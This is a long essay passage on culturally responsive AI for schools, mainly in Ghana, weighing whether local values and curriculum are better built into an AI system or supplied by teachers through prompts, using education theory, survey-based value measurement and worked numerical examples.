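# Culturally responsive AI: building local values into a system or supplying them through prompts

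## Culture, curriculum and the layers of an AI system

Culturally responsive AI is AI whose outputs fit the language, knowledge, norms and curriculum of the people who use it. The idea grew out of education research, and it matters more now that teachers in many countries plan lessons with chatbots that foreign companies trained largely on English text. *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026) recommends that such AI in Ghana should support local languages, include indigenous knowledge, use culturally meaningful scenarios and examples that match the curriculum, and take rural-urban differences into account.

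A teacher in Ghana's Ashanti Region who asks a general-purpose chatbot for a Grade 7 lesson on states of matter might get sound physics illustrated with snow on a driveway and a frozen hockey rink. Matthew Nyaaba and Xiaoming Zhai of the University of Georgia built the Culturally Responsive Lesson Planner, a tool that collects information from the teacher about local language, indigenous knowledge and community practices before writing a lesson. *Transforming Science Learning Materials in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the planner's lessons explained states of matter through palm oil processing and the making of fufu, a pounded dough, and used Asante Twi words such as *epono* for wooden furniture. Expert reviewers counted 48.5 cultural elements in the planner's output and 21 in that of GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model.

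So the general model's lessons had less local content, but they did have some. An earlier pilot, *Generative AI for Culturally Responsive Science Assessment* (2024), found a different weakness. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for questions on predators and prey suited to Ghana, the United States and China, it told the user to think of a predator and prey familiar from their own region, which left the teacher to supply the local content.

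Proponents of structural encoding think local culture and curriculum should be built into the parts of the system that affect every exchange, whatever the user types. Proponents of interactive prompting think this context should come up in conversation, either from the user or through questions the system asks.

### Culturally responsive pedagogy

Both camps borrow their aims from culturally responsive pedagogy, teaching that treats students' languages, knowledge and experience as resources for learning. In the early 1980s, anthropologists working in Hawaiian and Native American classrooms found that children did better when teachers used patterns of talk from their homes. The anthropologists called this teaching "culturally appropriate", "congruent", "compatible" or "responsive". In *Toward a Theory of Culturally Relevant Pedagogy*, Ladson-Billings (1995) objected that the first three words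 implied fitting the child to the school as it stood. She thought only "responsive" suggested a more dynamic relation between home and school. She named her own theory "culturally relevant".

Her evidence came from eight teachers in a small, low-income and mostly African-American school district in Northern California. Parents at local churches named the teachers they thought outstanding, and principals and colleagues drew up a separate list. Nine teachers appeared on both lists, and one declined to take part. Ladson-Billings visited the classrooms about three days a week for almost two years, and the teachers later met ten times to analyse videotapes of one another's lessons. She concluded that culturally relevant teaching should help students achieve academically, develop cultural competence, and understand and criticise the existing social order.

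In this theory, cultural competence is students' ability to draw on their own backgrounds and languages, as Ladson-Billings told Will and Najarro (2022) in an interview for *Education Week*. Papers on AI often use the phrase for an ability of the model instead. A chatbot may describe Asante customs in detail without making an Asante pupil more confident in using them.

The classroom examples show that the theory covers a wide range of teaching. One teacher used rap lyrics to teach the elements of poetry, then moved on to conventional verse. Another had her class search county archives, interview long-term residents and draw up a land-use plan for an abandoned shopping centre, which the students presented to the city council. When a group of pupils insisted that every princess has long blond hair, their teacher interrupted the lesson to read them an African folk tale she had not planned to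 use. Students in the eight classrooms did better on standardised tests than others in the district, though they generally still trailed students in middle-class communities. Since Ladson-Billings chose teachers who already had a reputation for excellence, her study describes such teaching but cannot establish how much of the result came from its cultural side.

Geneva Gay's *Culturally Responsive Teaching* (2000) put more weight on classroom method. *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) summarises her view that teachers should use students' cultural knowledge and frames of reference to make learning more meaningful. Achieve the Core, a website for teachers, quotes Gay on teachers who build "toward academic success from a basis of cultural validation and strength". Django Paris proposed "culturally sustaining pedagogy" in 2012.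 He worried that schools treat home culture as a temporary bridge to a dominant norm, and he wanted them to sustain students' languages, literacies and community practices for their own sake.

A lesson-planning tool would have to do different things to satisfy each of these theories. A familiar example in an English-language lesson partly meets Gay's goal. Paris's goal requires sustained work in the community's own language. Ladson-Billings also wanted students to question social arrangements, and in a companion article she called her approach "a pedagogy of opposition". The AI tools have mostly followed the less demanding reading. The framework in *Generative AI for Culturally Responsive Science Assessment*, which later Ghanaian work adopted, covers indigenous language, indigenous knowledge, race and ethnicity, religion, and family and community, but has no heading for social criticism.

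### Values, knowledge, language and curriculum

"Culture" in this literature covers four things, and a system can get one right and another wrong. Cultural values are what people think good, important or permissible. Cultural knowledge is what they know and do, from recipes and festivals to proverbs. The other two are language and the curriculum, which is the official statement of what each grade should learn and in Ghana comes from the National Council for Curriculum and Assessment (NaCCA). A chatbot could describe fufu correctly, in good Twi, and still give advice based on American values about whether a pupil may contradict an elder.

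*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides culture into what people produce, how they behave, and what they know and value. The Google Research team warns that when a model converses fluently in a local language, users can take its fluency as a sign of knowledge it lacks.

A lesson plan can also follow the national curriculum without reflecting local culture. In *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education*, Nyaaba, Nabang and colleagues (2025) asked four specialists in Ghanaian education to compare official NaCCA lesson plans with plans the specialists had generated using the lesson planner. The official plans followed the national standard, but the experts found them generic, and the computing plan was in English only. The planner's version of that lesson, on information security,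 had pupils discuss mobile-money PINs in a mixture of Dagbani and English.

The AI-generated lessons scored 4 for curriculum alignment in all four subjects. Their scores for cultural representation, which includes affirming diverse identities and challenging the idea of a single culture, averaged 2.25, with a low of 1.2 in mathematics. The lessons scored 3.75 for translation support and 2.25 for the use of cultural idioms. These scores are rough because the experts were rating lessons they had prompted themselves, and the published scale runs from 0 to 3 although the scores reach 4. Still, cultural representation scored lower than curriculum alignment in every subject.

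Language policy can also conflict with cultural fit. According to the 2024 pilot, Ghana's rules require schools to teach in the mother tongue up to Primary 3 and in English from Primary 4. A tool that strictly followed those rules would write the Grade 7 science lesson in English, while a tool built on Paris's theory would use a good deal of Twi. Twi may also be the wrong choice for some of the class. One of the experts remarked that local-language lessons still exclude learners who do not speak that language.

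### Where values enter an AI product

A chatbot that a teacher opens in a browser combines a language model with other software and several kinds of text. Values, knowledge and curriculum can enter this system at seven points.

The earliest layer is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The mix of documents shapes what the model knows, which languages it handles well and what it treats as normal. Some countries have responded by building their own models. *GenAITEd Ghana* (Nyaaba, Kyeremeh and colleagues, 2026) cites Japan's Fugaku-LLM, whose developers used a domestic supercomputer to improve the model's Japanese and avoid relying on foreign technology.

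Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples or preferences, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and can also use it to add a language or a set of norms. For example, India's AI4Bharat initiative fine-tuned a model called Airavata to follow instructions in Hindi.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer, which the model receives before the user's messages and which the user normally never sees. It does not change the model's weights. A developer might write that every lesson must use Ghanaian examples and follow the NaCCA format.

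Retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval, compares a teacher's request with passages in a chosen document store and adds the closest matches to the model's input. Curriculum suits this method because it is already written down. The Ghanaian assistant in *Glocalizing Generative AI in Education for the Global South* (2025), for example, works from course syllabi, lecture notes and past examination questions. Retrieval cannot supply oral knowledge that nobody has recorded.

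Program code and permissions, the ordinary software around the model, determine who may log in, which course's documents the search covers and which requests a filter stops. Code can block an action completely, which can be good or bad. Some of the 30 teachers whom Xiao and colleagues interviewed in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States ran into policy filters that they could not get past by rewording their requests.

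In a scripted dialogue, the system asks for context before it answers. In semi-automated prompting, a fuller version of this, the system also summarises what the user has told it and waits for confirmation. The developer writes the questions and the teacher supplies the content, so the method is partly built in and partly prompted. The lesson planner works this way, so its advantage over GPT-4o is not clear evidence for either approach.

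The last layer is the user's message. A teacher may mention the town, the pupils' languages and the local harvest, or may type only "lesson on states of matter".

| Layer | Who controls it | How long it lasts | What it costs to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The company or consortium that builds the model | As long as that version stays in service | A new training run, plus enough text in the language |
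| Fine-tuning | The model's developer, or anyone with access to the weights or a tuning service | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Good examples, computing time and fresh testing |
| System prompt | The developer of the application | Every conversation, until the developer edits it | Minutes to rewrite, longer to test |
| Retrieval | Whoever chooses the documents, such as a ministry or college | The store lasts until its keeper updates it; a passage serves the reply at hand | Digitising, permissions and upkeep |
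| Code and permissions | The developer and the institution running the service | Until the next software release | Programmers' time |
| Scripted dialogue | The developer writes the questions, the user answers | The script lasts until revision; the answers usually last one conversation | Little to rewrite, but it takes users' time at every use |
| User's message | The user | Usually one conversation, unless the product stores it | No money, but skill and effort each time |

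A system prompt can be present in every conversation and still be overridden by what the user types. System prompts, retrieved passages, scripted answers and user messages all reach the model as text in a single input. This text makes some replies more likely but guarantees none. Training affects every reply, but it also only shifts probabilities. Only code can strictly enforce a rule, and it works best for simple rules, such as which syllabus a student may open. "Structure" therefore covers layers that differ greatly in strength. GenAITEd Ghana, a prototype for the country's colleges of education, combines several of these layers on top of a model that OpenAI controls.

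Public descriptions often blur these distinctions. Ghana News Agency's *Ghana Charts a Bold Path for Ethical AI in Education* (2025) reports that other African countries admire Ghana's classroom apps as "AI trained on local values". The same article says that 29 NaCCA staff learned to build the apps in July 2025 and that 71 teachers piloted them. The apps apparently run on PlayLab AI, an outside platform. Building such an app usually means writing instructions and attaching documents, without training the model. If these apps were built that way, NaCCA controls the instructions and the curriculum, and the model's supplier controls the rest.

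### The World Values Survey and its map

Researchers need a human benchmark to test whether any of these layers changes a model's values, and many use the World Values Survey. Since 1981, its national teams have asked samples of adults in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and tolerance. They ask, for example, whether respondents believe in hell, whether they think abortion is ever justifiable, and whether they would choose freedom over security.

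The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed ten of the survey's measures into a two-dimensional map. They used factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few underlying scales behind answers that tend to go together. One axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, deference to authority and national pride, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and go with low trust in other people, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. Each question has a weight, called its loading, and a country's position on an axis is essentially the weighted sum of its average answers.

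Researchers then put the same questions to a model and plot its answers. If the model lands at (x₁, y₁) and a country at (x₂, y₂), the cultural distance between them is

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).

Several of the studies that report a Western leaning in general-purpose models rely on this calculation. Xiao and colleagues use "cultural distance" differently, to mean the gap between a chatbot's defaults and what a teacher's work requires, and they grade it by how much effort the teacher spends closing it. The two measures can differ, since a model might be close to Ghana on the map and still produce a lesson that takes an hour to repair.

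*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis based partly on work at Google, examines weaknesses of the map as a tool for measuring models. One is that a model's answers can change with the wording of the question. To show this, Johnson asked PaLM, a Google model from 2022, how important religion was in its life, then how unimportant, then with both words, in each order. She proposes averaging over sets of paraphrases and correcting for the model's bias towards particular answer options.

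An average can also hide how opinion is spread. A country split evenly between two extremes has the same mean as one where everybody is in the middle. Johnson therefore compares distributions of answers, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the answers, where p and q are the shares of the two populations choosing each answer, and it is zero when the distributions match. On whether respondents would object to homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to Russia's and Vietnam's and furthest from the Netherlands'. A model's overall position on the map therefore need not predict its answer to a particular question.

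For schools, the larger limitation is what the survey covers. It measures adults' values country by country and contains nothing about Dagbani vocabulary, palm oil or the Grade 7 syllabus. A national average also reveals little about the differences between Tamale and Accra. The map provides direct evidence about values, the first of the four components of culture, but only indirect evidence about the others.

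### Four meanings of "reliable"

Both camps claim that their approach is more reliable, and "reliable" can refer to four properties. Let s(u, t) be the quality of the reply that user u receives at turn t of a conversation, measured on whatever scale a study uses.

A system is good on average if the mean of s is high. Most of the studies measure this mean, including the one with the count of 48.5 cultural elements against 21.

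It is consistent across users if s varies little with u. If ten teachers all receive lessons worth 2 points, the average is the same as if five receive 3 and five receive 1, but in the second case the quality of the pupils' lessons depends on how well their teacher writes prompts. The designers of the 2024 assessment tool wanted this consistency, so that their script would serve teachers at every level of prompting skill. Chance also adds some variation. Their sample code set the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, at 0.7, so a teacher who typed the same request twice could get two different sets of questions.

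Persistence through a conversation means that a system's cultural responsiveness does not decline as the conversation goes on. A chatbot may open with Ghanaian examples but return to its defaults ten messages later, or abandon those examples as it follows the user's lead. Xiao and colleagues point out that a model has no single fixed default, since its output changes with the wording of a question and with what came earlier. A study that scores only one reply per prompt cannot detect drift over a conversation.

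Freedom from serious failures concerns how likely s is to fall below a minimum acceptable level. Dev and colleagues give the example of a meal plan that recommends a culturally taboo ingredient. In a school, the equivalent might be an insulting stereotype or a mistranslated term that teaches the wrong science. A system with a high average can still produce such failures, and small trials are poor at finding rare faults. In the Ghanaian pilot, 99% of teachers reported no errors in the content, which is encouraging, but only about errors that teachers notice. To be 95% confident that fewer than one lesson in a hundred contains a serious fault, an evaluator would need to check about 300 randomly chosen lessons and find no serious faults.

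## The case for building local values into the system

In January 2026 Nyaaba and colleagues offered GenAITEd Ghana as an example of values "encoded structurally rather than improvised interactionally". They objected to leaving cultural fit to each user. A lecturer who knows how to describe her college, course and students to a chatbot gets suitable material, while a colleague who types a single line gets an example about a hockey rink. The designers wanted the system to supply the local context for both lecturers, "rather than relying on individual prompt skill".

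The claim grew out of a framework on power imbalances in education that Nyaaba, Wright and Choi first circulated in 2024 and later published in a journal as *Generative AI and digital neocolonialism in global education* (2026). They use "digital neocolonialism" to mean that a few companies or countries, mostly Western, control a technology and its data in a way that echoes colonial rule. Between March and May 2024, they asked GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 short questions and sorted the faults they saw into six kinds. The models assumed a Western curriculum, stereotyped other cultures in images, planned lessons for well-equipped classrooms, handled minority languages badly and drew mostly white people. The sixth fault was the price of the advanced versions, over $20 a month.

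The framework has two routes to mitigation. On the design route, developers work within the culture a tool will serve, look for gaps in the training data before they cause harm, and move development away from a few Western technology centres. One example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand. About 2,500 people gave it recordings for a speech-recognition model, and the station kept control of the data. On the prompting route, teachers learn to put local context into their requests and to question the replies. The three researchers call the routes complementary and acknowledge that neither has been tested extensively in classrooms.

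Nyaaba and his later co-authors describe GenAITEd Ghana as both building local values in and supplying them through prompts, and the system does include scripted prompting. Their structural claim goes further than the framework behind it, which gave teachers' prompts an equal place.

### The argument in five premises

The reasoning for the structural claim is spread over a long discussion of sovereignty and responsible AI. Put in order, it runs as follows:

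1. General-purpose models default to values and assumptions that are foreign to many of the classrooms using them.
2. Most teachers lack the time or skill to correct those defaults by prompting.
3. Whatever a developer builds into a system reaches every user.
4. Officials and researchers can inspect and audit built-in rules.
5. Authority over the curriculum belongs to public institutions and not to each user's wording.

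On this view, a country that wants culturally responsive AI in its schools should build local values and curriculum into the system. Unlike the other premises, the one about public authority would still apply if every teacher wrote excellent prompts.

The 2024 tests support the premise about foreign defaults. When asked what seasons there are in a year, both models listed four, although West Africa has two main seasons. An introductory environmental science lesson was written as if pupils had their own computers or tablets. The model could also handle little Gurune, a language of Ghana's Upper East Region, when asked for another way to say "God is good" in it.

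The questions deliberately left out context to expose what a model assumes without it, so they cannot show that a model would fail with better instructions. According to the abstract, Gemini gave the same four seasons for Ghana and the United States, which would be a worse error, but the question printed in the findings mentions neither country. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models.

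Two other sources support the general pattern. *Global AI Cultures*, an opinion column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, attributes the English-language bias of most models to training data produced by a very homogeneous group of people. *From Human-Centered AI to Culturally Situated AI* (2026) cites survey evidence that several models express values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

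The evidence on teachers' time and skill is thinner. Nyaaba and colleagues review studies of MagicSchool.ai, a commercial lesson-planning service. Teachers who used it saved time, but they had to write specific prompts, check the results and adapt them to their own schools. Skill at prompting also affected how well trainee teachers could use it to write assessments. These studies show that prompting skill varies and matters, but they do not establish that most teachers lack it.

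Saving teachers time may be the stronger argument for building local values in. Ghana's apps for senior high schools are meant to serve more than 68,000 teachers. If each spent ten minutes a week typing in local context, the total would exceed 11,000 hours a week, and many would be entering the same facts about the same syllabus. Some teachers would also lack the knowledge to supply that context, however well they write prompts. For example, a teacher posted to a district whose language she does not speak cannot supply its proverbs.

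Almost by definition, values built into a system reach every exchange, but they don't necessarily affect every reply, because a user's message can override a system prompt.

Building local values into the system also makes them easier to audit, because a curriculum official can read one system prompt in an afternoon but could never read what 68,000 teachers type. GenAITEd Ghana is designed to attach curriculum references to its answers, so a reviewer can trace an answer to a particular learning indicator. However, the system prompt shows only what the developer asked the model to do. To learn what the model did, the reviewer needs conversation logs, which would record teachers' own prompts equally well. The underlying model also remains closed, and Nyaaba, Wright and Choi had to infer bias from outputs because OpenAI and Google do not disclose their training data.

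GenAITEd Ghana's designers argue that educational sovereignty requires more than local languages and data storage. They define it as control over "curricular meaning, instructional authority, and professional judgment". If each user could reword the syllabus through prompts, it would hardly be a national syllabus. Building in local values may also help teachers trust the system. One of the five teacher educators who reviewed it warned that examples that felt foreign could lead colleagues to see it as a "colonial" tool.

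This definition does not leave everything to a ministry, though, because professional judgment belongs to teachers. The premise is most convincing for the curriculum, which NaCCA already sets. It is less clear that public bodies have a right to choose a pupil's values.

### Reach against skill: a worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows why reach can matter more than quality. Suppose 100 teachers use a chatbot, and judges score each lesson's cultural responsiveness from 0 to 10. Without context, the chatbot's lessons score 3. A skilful prompt raises the score to 9, but only 20 teachers can write one. A developer could instead build in a default that raises every lesson to 6.

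With prompting alone, the average score is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2. With the built-in default, it is 6. The default scores three points lower than a good prompt, but its average is higher because it also helps the 80 teachers who do not write good prompts.

| Meaning of "reliable" | Prompting alone | Built-in default | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good on average | Mean of 4.2 | Mean of 6 | Built-in default |
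| Consistent across users | 20 teachers get 9, 80 get 3 | All 100 get 6 | Built-in default |
| Persistent through a conversation | Skilled teachers' scores fall from 9 to 6 by the tenth message unless they repeat the context | Scores fall from 6 to 5, because the system resends its instructions each time | Built-in default, by size of decline |
| Free from serious failures | 80 teachers fall below a minimum of 4, but one teacher's mistake stays with that teacher | Nobody falls below 4 unless the default contains a serious error, which could affect all 100 | Built-in default for everyday quality, prompting for containing errors |

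The 20 skilled teachers are better off prompting throughout, even at the tenth message.

The result depends on how many teachers can prompt well. Let L be the score without context, H the score with a good prompt and B the score with the built-in default. Prompting has the higher average when the share of skilled teachers exceeds

p = (B − L) / (H − L).

The threshold here is (6 − 3) / (9 − 3), or one half. A training course that raised the share of skilled teachers to 60% would give prompting an average of 6.6 and reverse the result. The result would also reverse if the built-in version scored only 4, because the threshold would drop to one in six and the original 20 skilled teachers would put prompting slightly ahead.

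A school system could also combine the two. If skilled teachers can add their own prompts to the default and still reach 9, the average rises to 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.6 with no training. If the built-in rules are so strict that every lesson comes out the same, those 20 teachers drop from 9 to 6. The structural case is therefore much stronger for a default that teachers can improve than for one they cannot change.

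### Politics in artifacts and values in design

The idea that a design can carry a political choice is much older than chatbots. In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", the political theorist Langdon Winner described two ways this can happen. Sometimes the design or arrangement of a device settles a dispute within a community. Other times a technology seems to require a certain political order, as he thought the atom bomb required a strict chain of command.

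Winner's best-known example was a set of low bridges over the roads from New York City to the Long Island beaches. In his telling, the planner Robert Moses made them too low for buses in order to keep away poor and Black residents, who relied on public transport. Such a bridge would stop every bus, whatever the driver wanted. A tutor that searches only the national syllabus similarly settles whose syllabus to use, so the question never comes up in the conversation.

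In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges concluded that the bridge story was "counterfactual". Winner's general point does not depend on the bridges. But people repeated the story for years as proof of a design's effects, and they can make the same mistake with an AI system by taking its designers' intentions as evidence of what it does.

Friedman, Kahn and Borning turned the general idea into a working method in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. They hold that a technology's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, and that designers should take account of this from the start. In the conceptual investigation, designers identify the people a design affects, including those who never use it, and the values at stake for them. They then use empirical studies to find out how people behave, which may differ from what people say they do. In the technical work,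 they examine how existing features help or hinder a value and build new features. Designers applying the method to a lesson planner would count pupils and parents among the people affected, although only teachers use it directly.

One of their cases closely resembles the dispute over prompting. Cookies are small files that websites store on a user's computer, often to track visits. Between 1995 and 1999, the makers of the two main browsers gave users more ways to manage cookies but kept accepting all cookies as the default. Internet Explorer users who wanted to refuse third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time, and novices got the default.

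The research team modified the open-source Mozilla browser so that a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red, and a click opened the controls. While testing it, the team realised that too many requests for consent could wear people down until they accepted or refused by rote. Any planner that questions a teacher at length before every lesson has the same problem, which is a reason to build more values into the system. But the team's solution gave users better information and easier control, and left the decisions to them. Value sensitive design therefore supports careful defaults more clearly than it supports fixed rules.

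### When a value counts as embedded

Brey (2009) links value sensitive design to what he calls the embedded values approach in computer ethics. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, defines "embedded" more strictly. On his account, a technology embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value and if proper use of it promotes the value. It must also promote the value because of how they designed it.

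A sea dike meets this test for safety. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because its makers designed it to cut bread. A badly designed pacemaker also fails the test, because it does not help patients even though its makers intended it to.

The test is harder to apply to AI systems because they include people and institutions as well as software, and nobody designs the whole system at once. Van de Poel therefore relaxes the first condition, so that a system embodies a value if it promotes that value because of components that somebody designed to promote it. A college's rule that lecturers review AI-written lessons could be one such component.

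One example is a tutor for student teachers that must stay within the NaCCA curriculum, where the value is fidelity to that curriculum. The tutor easily meets the design condition, because the developers wrote the instructions and chose the documents for this purpose. The condition about use requires evidence that student teachers who use the tutor as intended end up with lessons that follow the curriculum. A tutor that prints the correct learning indicator above a lesson pitched at the wrong grade would fail in the same way as the pacemaker.

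The connection between the conditions is harder to establish. Science curricula around the world overlap, so a general chatbot will also teach some of the same facts, such as that ice melts. An evaluator would have to remove the instructions and documents, ask the same questions again and see whether the lessons became less faithful to the curriculum. If they did not, the evaluator could not credit the built-in parts. Nyaaba and colleagues tested whether their system worked, compared its features with policy frameworks and asked experts for their opinions, but did not test the system with the instructions and documents removed.

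A tutor's fit with local culture would need to be tested separately from its fit with the curriculum. The Ghanaian specialists who examined official NaCCA lesson plans found them generic, so a tutor that copied those plans faithfully could follow the national curriculum but reflect very little of Ghanaian culture.

### From embedded to reliable

Even a tutor that passed both tests might not be reliable. Van de Poel's definition applies to proper use under normal circumstances. He distinguishes the values a system embodies from those it realises in practice, which depend on how people use it. A reliable tutor has to realise its values in practice, including when teachers are hurried, requests are odd or conversations are long.

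The definition also sets no minimum size for the effect. If a set of instructions raised the average lesson in the worked example from 3 to 3.5, the tutor would promote local relevance because of its design, and van de Poel's conditions would hold even though most lessons would still be poor. The conditions can also hold when results differ widely between users or when the tutor drifts back to the model's defaults after ten messages. Calling a value "embedded" therefore supports only the claim that the system tends in the right direction. Each of the four kinds of reliability needs a separate measurement.

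Van de Poel argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that AI systems are harder to control than older technologies, and more prone to unintended effects, because they learn and evolve. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) conclude that designers must modify value sensitive design before applying it to AI. If a system changes so that it no longer promotes a value it once embodied, it can lose that value.

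This could happen to a Ghanaian tutor even if nobody in Ghana changed its instructions. The model's supplier might replace it with a version that follows the same instructions differently. GenAITEd Ghana can also send requests to models from several suppliers, depending on cost and speed, so the same instructions may produce different behaviour from one question to the next. An audit of the instructions alone would miss both changes. The developers would need to repeat their tests whenever the model changed.

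Some philosophers reject the idea that values can be embedded in a system. They argue that values exist in people's interpretations and that computer code contains none. In a study by Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), for example, fewer women than men saw a gender-neutral advertisement for science and engineering jobs on a social network, because other advertisers were bidding more for young women's attention. Nobody could have found that bias by reading the code. *From Human-Centered AI to Culturally Situated AI* similarly describes values as "not static objects that can be fully specified in advance". An instruction to respect elders, for instance, leaves open whether a pupil may correct a grandparent's account of malaria.

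This objection counts against the view that a ministry can write down a culture once and be finished. It is weaker against the modest structural claim, which is only that some components bring a system's output closer to what local people recognise as suitable. Under that claim, the built-in text is a draft that people revise as interpretations change.

### When the built-in part is wrong

A good default is valuable because it reaches many classes, but a mistake in a default spreads just as widely. If the system's glossary gives the wrong Twi word for evaporation, every class that uses the glossary may learn it.

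With invented numbers again, suppose that anyone who writes local context has a 5% chance of including a serious error. If 100 teachers each write their own, about five classes will be affected. If one official writes it for everyone, there is a 5% chance that all 100 classes will be. The expected number of affected classes is five either way, but building the context in makes failures rarer and larger. A ministry can reduce the risk by having several people check the text, which individual teachers seldom have time to arrange.

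Defenders of the structural approach can also reply that a shared error is easier to find, and that one correction fixes it for everyone. Suppose each teacher who uses the faulty glossary has a 3% chance of noticing and reporting the mistake. After 100 teachers have each taught the lesson once, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. A teacher who put the same mistake in her own prompt would need about 33 lessons, on average, to notice it, and her correction would help only her own pupils.

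The calculation assumes that teachers notice errors independently. If they all learned the same wrong word at college, or few of them read the language, a hundred users may be no better at finding the error than one. The reply also requires somebody with the authority and staff to act on the reports. The browser makers could have changed their cookie default with a single update, but Friedman and colleagues found it unchanged four years later.

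GenAITEd Ghana further complicates the argument because it lets lecturers build their own AI agents for their courses. Student teachers cannot rewrite these agents, so for them the agent is built in. But its quality depends on the skill of the lecturer who built it. One of the expert reviewers warned that a lecturer who did not know how to customise an agent could produce "a poorly configured AI" that gives students wrong answers. Unequal prompting skill is therefore still a problem, and one lecturer's weak instructions now affect a whole class.

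Some faults also have no agreed correction. Officials can replace a wrong word for evaporation with the right one. But if the default examples all come from cocoa farming in the south, teachers in the drier north may reasonably object, and southern teachers would make the same complaint about a default based on millet.

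## The case for supplying values in conversation

The practical argument for interactive prompting is that if every teacher tells the chatbot what her own district grows, northern classes get millet, southern classes get cocoa, and no official has to choose between them. Some researchers add a theoretical argument, which a teacher can reject while still accepting the practical one. They think people make and remake culture as they deal with one another, so nobody can write it down beforehand as a list of values for a machine to apply.

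### Cheap, current and local

*Prompting for Equity*, a guide from ASCD, an American association for educators, offers a template that tells the chatbot to act as "a culturally responsive curriculum designer" and leaves blanks for the grade, the subject and the area. A school could start using it the same day, without a budget or a ministry's approval. The guide suggests that teachers write the prompt in front of the class, so that pupils investigate a problem in their own community instead of writing a theoretical essay on national inequality. This gives pupils a chance to practise the social criticism Ladson-Billings wanted.

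The template is free, but access to a good model may cost money. *Glocalizing Generative AI in Education for the Global South* warns that the price of a premium subscription would keep many student teachers from making full use of the assistant it describes.

A prompt also works on a new model as soon as the model comes out, while a customised system may fall behind. The same design study cites a 2024 test by Liu, Ho and Wu, who gave several models Taiwan's specialist examination in emergency medicine. Customised versions of GPT scored higher than GPT-4 but lower than GPT-4o, a newer model with no customisation. A country that spent a year fine-tuning a model could likewise find that a newer general model performs better. A teacher who uses a prompt can paste it into the new model, though she would still have to check the first few lessons.

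Prompts can be more local than any national default. One specialist who compared the lesson planner with official NaCCA plans used the planner to prepare an art and design lesson for 45 pupils in Daffiama-Bussie-Issa, a district in Ghana's Upper West Region. The lesson drew on engraved calabashes, woven baskets and Dagaare pottery, and pupils could collect some materials themselves, such as leaves and sticks. The official plan relied on textbook diagrams and online images. NaCCA could add a page on Dagaare art to a national system, but the teacher would still have to supply details such as what her pupils' families make.

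The teacher also stays in charge. If she dislikes an example, she can replace it immediately without persuading a developer to change it for everyone. The specialists rated the planner's lessons highest for teacher agency, which includes the freedom to revise and customise a plan.

### Semi-automated prompting, step by step

All this assumes that the teacher gives the chatbot useful context. Semi-automated prompting is a way to get it from her. *Glocalizing Generative AI in Education for the Global South* places the method between automated prompts, which need nothing from the user, and manual prompts, which the user writes from scratch. The system asks short questions, and the user picks a number, fills in a blank or types a few words. An early version, in the 2024 assessment tool, first asked the teacher whether she wanted help and told her to type "Yes" or "No".

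Details vary between tools, but for a lesson plan the full sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. The system asks for the grade, subject and topic.
2. It asks where the school is and which languages the pupils speak.
3. It asks about local knowledge or practices connected with the topic, and follows up if an answer is vague.
4. It summarises what the teacher has told it.
5. The teacher confirms the summary or corrects it.
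6. The system writes the lesson, and the teacher can ask for changes.

Suppose a teacher in Bolgatanga, in the Upper East Region, types "lesson on evaporation". The system prompts her for the grade, and she types "Basic 5". It then prompts her for the town and the pupils' languages, and she types "Bolgatanga, mostly Gurune, some Hausa". The next question is whether people nearby do anything that makes water evaporate. She types "brewing" and, after a follow-up question about what they brew, "pito", a beer made from millet or sorghum.

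The system now summarizes the plan and asks the teacher to confirm it. The plan is a Basic 5 lesson on evaporation for mostly Gurune-speaking pupils in Bolgatanga, built around the brewing of pito, a beer, with key terms in Gurune and English. The teacher remembers as she reads it that several of her pupils come from Muslim families, so she types "use drying okra instead". The system repeats the summary with okra in place of pito, and she types "yes". It then writes a lesson in which pupils weigh sliced okra before and after a day in the sun.

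She has typed fewer than twenty words and needed no knowledge of prompting. She had not thought about religion until she saw in the summary that beer was at the centre of her lesson, and a longer questionnaire might not have brought it to mind.

### How far the questions replace skill

A script removes much of the need for prompting skill that GenAITEd Ghana's designers complained about, because the teacher no longer has to know which facts the model needs or how to phrase them. Nyaaba, who led that project, had already helped to design this remedy when he led the work on *Generative AI for Culturally Responsive Science Assessment*. He has also taught the method to teachers in the United States. According to the University of Georgia's *Generative AI workshop helps local educators create culturally responsive assessments* (2025), he told them that ordinary ChatGPT "may or may not" draw much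 on students' lives, and that a customised version with built-in questions performs better.

Some independent evidence suggests that guidance helps inexperienced teachers. *LessonPlanner* (2024) describes a system that leads novices through a lesson using psychologist Robert Gagné's nine "events of instruction", which run from gaining the class's attention to helping pupils apply what they have learned. In a small experiment with 12 participants, the system improved the lesson plans and reduced the effort of writing them. The experiment tested guidance on teaching method, and its results may not carry over to guidance on culture.

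The invented figures from the earlier comparison show how much a script could change. In that example, 20 of 100 teachers could write a prompt that produced a lesson worth 9 points, and a built-in default gave everyone 6. Suppose that a script brings the other 80 teachers up to 8 if they answer its questions fully, but only to 4 if they type "Ghana" and click through. If a share f of them answer fully, the average is

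0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × (8f + 4(1 − f)) = 5 + 3.2f.

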